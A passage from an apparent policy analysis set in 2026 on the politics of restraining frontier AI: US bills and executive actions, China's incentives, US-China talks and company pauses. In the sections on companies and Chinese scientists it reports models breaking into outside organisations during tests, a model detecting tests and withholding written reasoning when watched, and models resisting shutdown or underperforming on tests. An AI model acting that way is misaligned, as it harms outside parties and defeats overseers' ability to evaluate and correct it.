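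Unions, parents and safety researchers can all defend the states' powers, because each may hope to win something in a state legislature. A federal law would force them to choose what to ask for. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) observes that Democratic bills tend to target people who misuse AI, to make fake videos for example, while Republican bills more often target the models. A bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley would require developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before deployment, and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal supports it. On the left, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

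Children's safety attracts the broadest support. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had eight Democratic and four Republican co-sponsors in April, but it would not slow frontier AI development. Companies could therefore divide their opponents by accepting age checks to satisfy parents and paying for new power stations to satisfy the neighbours of data centres. They could then fight only the safety researchers, who have far fewer votes behind them. The researchers could probably best protect themselves by trading support in advance, so that a bill with rules for children and workers also contains limits on frontier models. Solingen's coalitions held together through similar bargains.

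### What the three bills would restrain

By early December Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how far they would regulate AI development.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
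|---|---|---|---|
| Backers in Congress | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |
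| Pace of development | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in what goes into development, and require human oversight |

MONITOR would mainly delay releases. The SAFE AI Act would go further. It would have evaluators test models before companies use them internally, and its oversight rule could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

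Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it is signed, though the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If the president signed it in March 2027, its rules on the pace of AI development would begin in September 2028. If AI advances as fast as Amodei fears, several generations of models could appear before then.

FRONTIER has lost its formal Republican support. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the original version in July. Its supporters included Fathom, whose chief executive said competing independent verifiers would work better than fixed rules (endorsement published by Capitol Releases). In September, Obernolte hoped to combine it with the rest of the package for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). He has not signed on to the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

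Republican votes matter because a bill needs 60 Senate votes and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Public First's support for Maloy's campaign suggests that pro-regulation money can help a Republican take this position, although Maloy had already introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks. More Republicans may follow if they expect AI to hurt them in 2028. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-wrote a bill requiring a way to shut down advanced systems, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

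### What the administration said and did

Trump's officials began taking the risks more seriously before the companies asked for a slowdown. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cyberattack abilities. The president's order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews of new models.

Trump's remarks on regulating AI were mixed. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early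 November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Meanwhile, the government demanded more of companies. The task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

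Trump announced the task force a month before the vote, so electoral defeat cannot explain it. Fear of defeat might, since only 31 per cent of adults approved of his handling of AI in late September, but the summer's cyberattacks are at least as good an explanation. Whatever the motive, oversight by executive order suits a president better than a statute does, because he can take credit for it, relax it for a favoured company or in a bad quarter, and keep telling supporters that he opposes regulation. That flexibility also gives rivals and investors little reason to expect the oversight to last.

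### The cost of ending a boom

A president who slowed AI would also risk a slump. Suppose AI investment reaches the 2.5 per cent of American output projected for 2027, new limits cut it by a fifth, and half of the lost spending would have gone on imported chips and equipment. The direct loss would be about 0.25 per cent of output, which a growing economy could absorb. A halt that ended all AI investment would cost five times as much, before counting the effect of falling share prices on consumer spending. These cuts are illustrative, but they show why a politician might accept a waiting period between models and refuse a halt.

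The AI boom has done little for the politicians who presided over it. Voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats in November, and many saw data centres as a cause of higher bills. In Fox News's December 2025 poll, 44 per cent expected AI to widen income inequality over five years and 20 per cent expected it to narrow the gap. A politician defending the investment therefore has to persuade people that they will share in the gains.

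Voters usually punish the president's party for a bad economy, so congressional Democrats could press for limits knowing that Trump's party would take much of the blame if investment fell. In the payoff table used earlier, the domestic reward for moderate restraint, *b*, is now probably positive for most Democrats in Congress and close to zero for many Republicans. For Trump, the reward may be positive for audits but is very likely negative for a halt.

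### What the security agencies want

Security agencies can press for restraint without help from voters. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they found, and they say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The NSA also called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards.

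In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause.

The NSA had its own good reasons to ask. If AI can break the codes that protect government secrets, publishing the method would expose those secrets before anyone could replace the codes. The agency also breaks other countries' codes, so it could gain from keeping a new method to itself. A small team working with the NSA would limit who learned of the weaknesses while leaving the government free to exploit them.

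Such an agency can make it harder for the industry's lobbyists to use the China argument, because few politicians will call it soft on China. But while it has reason to oppose the publication or theft of dangerous research, it has much less reason to want American models to improve more slowly, since it may hope to use them. In cryptography, its request would have slowed one line of work at two companies without affecting how quickly either could train its next general-purpose model.

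## What would China's leaders gain or lose by restraining AI?

Xi Jinping's hold on power depends on the loyalty of senior officials in the Chinese Communist Party, the army and the security services rather than on winning elections. He also needs the public calm enough that none of those officials sees an advantage in replacing him. Growth, jobs, social order, control of information and a reputation for standing up to the United States all help with both. Frontier AI strengthens the party in some of these areas and threatens it in others, so Xi's incentive to hold back depends a good deal on the kind of restraint proposed.

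### What the party needs from AI

Economic growth is the strongest reason for China's leaders not to slow AI development. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, find that China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The leadership had already seen the risks of restraint after cracking down on the country's technology companies between 2020 and 2022. When ChatGPT then appeared, the gap with the United States alarmed Chinese leaders into reconsidering how far to control such companies and how far to encourage them, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. Realists would expect this response to a rival's lead, although a weak economy after the pandemic gave Beijing another reason to repair relations with its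 companies.

The party has reason to be cautious about AI because large layoffs could turn people against it. But slowing adoption in offices and factories would protect jobs much more directly than delaying the next frontier model. The public doesn't seem to be demanding either. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that Chinese people appear much more optimistic about AI than people in much of the West, and that many greeted the video generator Seedance with pride.

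The party has already restrained AI to protect social order and its control of information. China's first three major sets of AI rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of all three. Developers must register their models and test them before release, mainly to show that the models will not produce forbidden content. In 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some major platforms had suspended chatbots that play human-like characters while reviewing them under new rules.

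These measures show that Beijing can make large companies withdraw a popular product, which Congress has rarely managed. But they restrict only release and use, so a company that passes the content tests is free to make its next model as capable as it can. AI also helps censors and police review far more messages and camera footage than people could. The rules may even have sped up the industry. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they give the public little protection and help the industry by signalling what the state supports and coordinating those involved.

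An AI system that escaped human control would be a different kind of threat to the party, which tolerates no rival centre of power. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that China must keep improving its measures "to forestall loss of control". A leader who believes that warning has a selfish reason for restraint that does not depend on voters, trade or trust in Washington.

The domestic appeal of standing up to the United States could favour either restraining AI or pressing ahead. Slowing down at America's request would look like submission, especially for a government that has turned inward, as Solingen thinks Xi's has. Negotiating limits as Washington's equal would raise Xi's prestige. Restraint agreed between the two presidents could therefore help Xi more at home than the same restraint adopted alone.

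### Racing for the best model or for the widest use?

Chinese policy documents can support two interpretations. One is that Beijing mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. Its largest recent programme, the "AI+" plan of 2025, promotes adoption across the economy. Xi's Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), addressed AI governance, and Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) puts openness, cooperation and innovation first among his points. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Samm Sacks reports that many of the visitors gathered around humanoid robots. She also visited stands selling actuators, which move a robot's joints and could help industrial robots do finer work.

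On the other interpretation, China is racing for the most capable systems and has good reason not to advertise it. Transformer notes that the 2017 national AI plan already set the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. After ChatGPT, China's leaders were alarmed by a gap in frontier models, at a time when few Chinese businesses used them. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. An analyst in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says the Chinese army wants AI that lets it decide faster than its enemies.

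Beijing's handling of scarce chips is better evidence of its priorities than its speeches, and it suggests that Beijing values self-sufficiency above speed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while it tried to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government determined to have the strongest model as soon as possible would buy every advanced chip it could. The evidence is limited, because Bessent has an interest in defending US policy, and Chinese companies could rent chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them until Washington tightened its rules that month.

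The companies do seem to be racing. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times report from November, cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. So the state's plans fit the first interpretation better, and the companies' behaviour fits the second. The two goals overlap, since a better model is useful in more jobs. But if wide use is Beijing's priority, it would lose less from a limit on the next generation of models than from a limit on adoption, as long as the limit on models did not leave the United States permanently ahead.

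### Who has a say in Beijing

Competing ministries and agencies of similar rank issue most of the binding rules. Their roles in this table come from Sheehan, and the last column is inferred from those roles.

| Body | Role in AI policy | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Writes and enforces the main rules; oversees testing | Stricter testing adds to its authority |
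| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy; coordinates AI policy; leads the AI+ plan | Slower adoption would count as its failure |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses and technical standards | Wants more adoption, but has a part in regulation |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises party leaders on science; funds large projects | Can pass on warnings, but also wants breakthroughs |
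| Ministry of State Security | Foreign intelligence; helps test for cyber weaknesses | Wants dangerous abilities kept from others, perhaps for its own use |

The CAC has more direct access to Xi, because his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the party commission it serves. But the NDRC has gained influence since ChatGPT's release. Party leaders asked it to coordinate AI policy, and a new data agency under it took over some of the CAC's powers in 2023.

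A powerful ministry backs AI adoption, but none backs frontier safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Ten agencies issued rules on AI ethics reviews in April 2026, but the system relies mainly on institutions reviewing themselves, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft of a comprehensive law.

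Local governments mostly add to the pressure for speed. Their officials depend on superiors for promotion, and their chances improve with growth and new industries. Zhang counts local AI laws among the measures that help the industry.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot can't fund candidates as American companies do, but they can influence policy in other ways. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) found that policy researchers at large platform companies helped shape the early rules, together with academics, journalists and mid-level officials. The companies want to grow, but since the crackdown they know how much they depend on the party's goodwill. If Xi decided to slow them down, they would be far less likely to stop him than American companies would be to stop Congress.

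### The scientists who warn of catastrophe

Some of China's best-known scientists share the fears of Western safety researchers. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, has called for attention to "existential risks" and warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes.

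The association's origins show how such people can get the government to listen. In 2024 the Biden administration was assembling a network of national safety institutes, and foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered. Scientists and policy experts who cared about safety used this to press their government for one. Agencies then competed to own it, Sheehan reports, and the government settled on an association of existing organisations. It is unclear whether the association has any power that its members lacked. Foreign demands strengthened a domestic group, as they did at the Bonn summit that Putnam studied, although the Chinese scientists won much less than the group at Bonn.

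Their concerns have also reached official texts. In September 2026, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published a framework in which it says AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether AI may advance beyond human control. The framework also covers reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. This account comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a selection of encouraging statements compiled by the advocacy group MIRI, so it doesn't show how common such views are. But the committee's work matters more than a speech would, because its previous framework is already guiding new technical standards.

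*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers it quite unlikely that Chinese experts' warnings are mainly meant to mislead other countries, though it finds it plausible that some experts speak up partly to join a global class of visionaries. Coverage in the Chinese press also suggests that the warnings are not mainly a performance for foreigners. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. It found that 85 per cent reported the arguments without taking a position. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and some translators cut passages that named the Communist Party as a threat.

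Chinese writers can therefore warn that people may lose control of AI, but they can't easily warn that AI might give the party too much control. American legislators and judges can oppose a race over that second concern, but their Chinese counterparts could hardly do so in public.

### Why China gives models away

Chinese companies have released many of their best models with open weights, and Xi has encouraged this. A company slightly behind the leader cannot charge as much, so it gives its model away to win users, then sells them cloud services and support. Foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run the model on their own chips. Officials benefit too, because free models spread AI quickly through Chinese industry and let Beijing present itself as more generous than Washington.

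Open release also makes later restraint harder, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but could still let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

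Suppose a Chinese developer builds a restricted model and a Brazilian bank wants to use it. The developer could give the bank access through its servers in China without a licence, but would need one to install a copy on the bank's own machines. The draft therefore favours selling access to a model rather than supplying a copy, and selling access is also more profitable.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Restricting exports to prevent misuse would restrain only the release of models, since companies could still train them just as quickly. The proposal also suggests that Beijing now sees its best models as assets worth guarding, as a state in a race would, though the exemptions show that it has not given up on openness. The effect will depend largely on how officials use the licences, since they could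 approve nearly every open release or quietly hold back the strongest models.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments had not formally discussed the risks of AI since May 2024. Later in 2024, they had agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Trump and Xi met twice more by the end of November 2026.

| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI | What remained unclear |
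|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue between the governments | Agenda and participants |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Shenzhen, November | According to Bessent, no major military operation without human involvement | The exact terms, since neither side published any |

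The dialogue's name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what would justify using the incident channel. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

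The evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it either, but reports that Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

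None of these results limits how fast either country develops AI. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi has not publicly proposed a limit on the pace either. Talks and hotlines do almost no political harm to either leader at home, and they let Xi present China and the United States as two great powers managing the world's most important technology together.

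The meetings also protect gains that matter more to China's economy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists a plan to cut tariffs on 30 billion dollars of trade and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. Xi might therefore accept modest AI commitments to keep relations calm, whatever he thinks of AI's risks. He would presumably want much more in return for slowing Chinese developers, probably starting with chips. China used the 2024 dialogue to object to American chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

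### How Chinese commentators read the American slowdown

Most of the Chinese reaction to Amodei's September proposal was suspicious. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who think the companies asking for a slowdown and the politicians rejecting one both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wants to keep going while the others slow down. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, but criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

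Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a more careful case in June, after Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they note that the company had filed confidentially to go public three days before the call and released new models five days after it. They also doubt that anyone could verify a pause, and conclude that no state is inclined to limit its own capabilities. Anthropic's two limits on military use rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but Chinese readers have little reason to find them reassuring because, according to the researchers, they mainly protect the American public.

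Chinese specialists are more open to cooperation on narrower risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic but suggests joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing, partly because one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wants both sides to share methods and incident reports as equals, and says China would not accept reviews designed by the United States alone.

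These specialists do not speak for the government, but they show which proposals a Chinese official could defend. A shared testing method or a channel for communicating about incidents would put China on an equal footing with the United States. Under Amodei's plan, China would eventually be asked to slow down while American chip controls kept it behind, and any official who supported that could be accused of helping the United States stay ahead.

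### What outsiders cannot see

Sheehan calls his account of Chinese AI policy partly informed speculation, because bureaucratic rivalries are hard to follow from abroad. Beijing never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and he cannot confirm how it works. Outsiders do not know what advice Xi gets on AI, or whether the state is funding a secret project to build superintelligence.

Even published documents can be ambiguous because, as Sheehan points out in Grace Shao's interview, Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of rogue systems, foreign hackers or forbidden political content. The party also censors criticism of itself, so a lack of public opposition to a policy is weak evidence that few officials dislike it.

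This uncertainty makes restraint harder to justify in Washington. In the earlier payoff table, an American president does better by holding back only if the probability that China also holds back is greater than 2 − *b*, where *b* is the president's own domestic reward. Suppose American officials think Xi's reward is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. China races regardless if the reward is 0.5, but if it is 1.5, China holds back when it trusts the United States to do the same. The chance that China holds back is then at most 50 per cent, so the president needs a reward of more than 1.5. If officials knew that Xi's reward was 1.5, and each side trusted the other to hold back, the president would need a reward of only more than 1.

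## Have companies slowed down when it cost them?

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed some training and some releases in 2026, and both probably lost time or money as a result. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and Anthropic's models improved faster over the year than they had before. There is little sign that Google, xAI or Meta slowed down at all.

### What Anthropic delayed

In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Most of the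 training had resumed by 1 September. The transfers began in April, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), so the incidents cannot explain all of them.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely and to protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic also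 stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after he first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic's other new measure is a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help develop its successors. The wait slows research little unless the new model is far better than the old one, because staff can keep using the old one in the meantime. It would set the company back by little more than a day if the new model made research 10 per cent faster, and by a week if the new model doubled the speed of research.

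Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or checks whether staff observe the 14 days. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its 26 October prospectus, which told investors that it was delaying pretraining "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the delay is probably real. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prevent theft of its main product, so safety may not account for all six weeks.

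### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

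That estimate is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

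Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, which it does not, Anthropic would have 46 weeks of work left in the year. Those weeks would produce as much progress as 92 weeks used to at twice the old pace, or 60 weeks at 1.3 times the old pace. The delay would cancel the speedup only if the true speedup were close to 1.1 times, the lowest of METR's results.

The figures show that the restraint by Amodei's company is small compared with the speed-up he was worried about. This doesn't prove that he was insincere. He had given the speed-up as a reason for slowing down, and METR finished its work in October, so it could not measure the effect of a delay that began in November.

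Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on Anthropic's account of its own speed.

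Anthropic's August risk report shows the problem with relying on such an account. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

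### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic announced on 7 April that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. Amodei later said the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the best recent example of an AI company holding back at its own expense, since Anthropic had a finished product that customers would have paid for.

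Since then Anthropic has finished at least three more models that it did not release during METR's assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the company finished training these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5.

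A company that withholds such a model gives up sales but can still use the model to build the next one. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude leads 26 per cent of the work on AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Withholding a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but does much less to reduce the danger that the company's own systems will improve faster than anyone can control them.

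Rivals and regulators cannot easily see this work. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are serving ordinary customers or training a more powerful model. Published test scores can also mislead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* shows that the argument that Mythos was a single jump, with no change in the general rate of progress, fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. Someone who looked only at the public models could still make that argument.

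Companies also keep models to themselves for different reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, too specialised to sell, or too useful to competitors. Only the first reason concerns safety. A rival that sees no new product from Anthropic therefore has little reason to believe Anthropic is holding back for safety, and so little reason to hold back itself.

### OpenAI paused a training run and then released the model

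On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work because its new model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's statement days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too.

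OpenAI's pause stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The pause was expensive because a large run occupies many chips, but it did not settle whether the model Astra was safe. Researchers who tested Astra found that it detected that it was being tested about half the time, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

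On 28 September, by contrast, OpenAI halted the rollout of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Stopping a release that customers expect loses a company sales and causes it some embarrassment. The damage is smaller if a corrected version follows quickly, and the company can still use the halted model for research.

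On 30 November, OpenAI called for more restraint than it had shown. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said they would rather never build one than lose control of it. They proposed requiring companies to prove they were protected against the risks of each level of ability before moving to the next. But they gave no thresholds or timetable, and did not say who would enforce the limits.

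Altman had also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. The delay makes staff and early investors wait longer to sell their shares, and OpenAI wait longer for new capital. That is a cost, but it slows frontier AI development only if OpenAI runs short of money for chips. Staying private also lets OpenAI avoid quarterly scrutiny from shareholders, which could make a later pause easier. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week of Altman's statement, so waiting may have made financial sense too.

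### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's head supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Releases don't show how fast a company is training, since several products can come from one large training run. Still, Google kept the sales it would have lost by delaying the models. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development Amodei wants to slow.

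Google had similar safety reasons for caution. In September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal*, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May.

Musk agreed with Amodei's essay but predicted that research would not slow, and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster, so his words and his company's conduct are fairly consistent. Meta's are too, because Zuckerberg never endorsed a slowdown. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had entered another company's systems during a security test, and blamed an outside testing firm for setting up the test incorrectly. The companies that made the strongest public statements about danger also account for most of the documented delays, so the statements are some evidence of how a company will act. But two companies slowing down by a few weeks cannot moderate a race if three others keep their pace.

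### What investors and customers reward

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the largest initial public offering on record raised $81 billion. When Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later, the shares rose 15.9 per cent in a day, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The September fall in AI shares looks like the opposite reaction.

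Neither movement is good evidence of what investors think about restraint. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that November day, which forced many funds to buy the stock. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. The September fall followed a proposal to slow the whole industry, which would threaten sales of chips and data centres as well as AI models. Investors might well accept a six-week delay at one company and still sell their shares over a long slowdown.

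Some critics even think the warnings help sell shares. Tech Trenches lists several that came close to a product launch or a financing event, including the June call for a pause, which researchers at Fudan University also linked to Anthropic's plans to go public. The author admits that this cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic was releasing models every few months that year and preparing its listing, so almost any statement would have fallen near a launch or a financing event. In its prospectus, Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, which would be odd to stress if caution were only a sales pitch.

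Revenue gives companies a stronger reason to hurry. In 2025 Anthropic earned most of its money by selling other businesses access to its models (Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, 2025), so its sales depend heavily on having a better model than its rivals. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold.

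At tenfold growth, revenue rises by about 30 per cent every six weeks. If a delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, the company would earn about 23 per cent less than planned at any given date. At OpenAI's rate of growth, the shortfall would be 12 to 15 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because existing models keep selling during a delay. Anthropic will not lose most of this revenue until the postponed model would have gone on sale, probably months after January, so its investors have not yet had to bear the loss.

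### What employees can do

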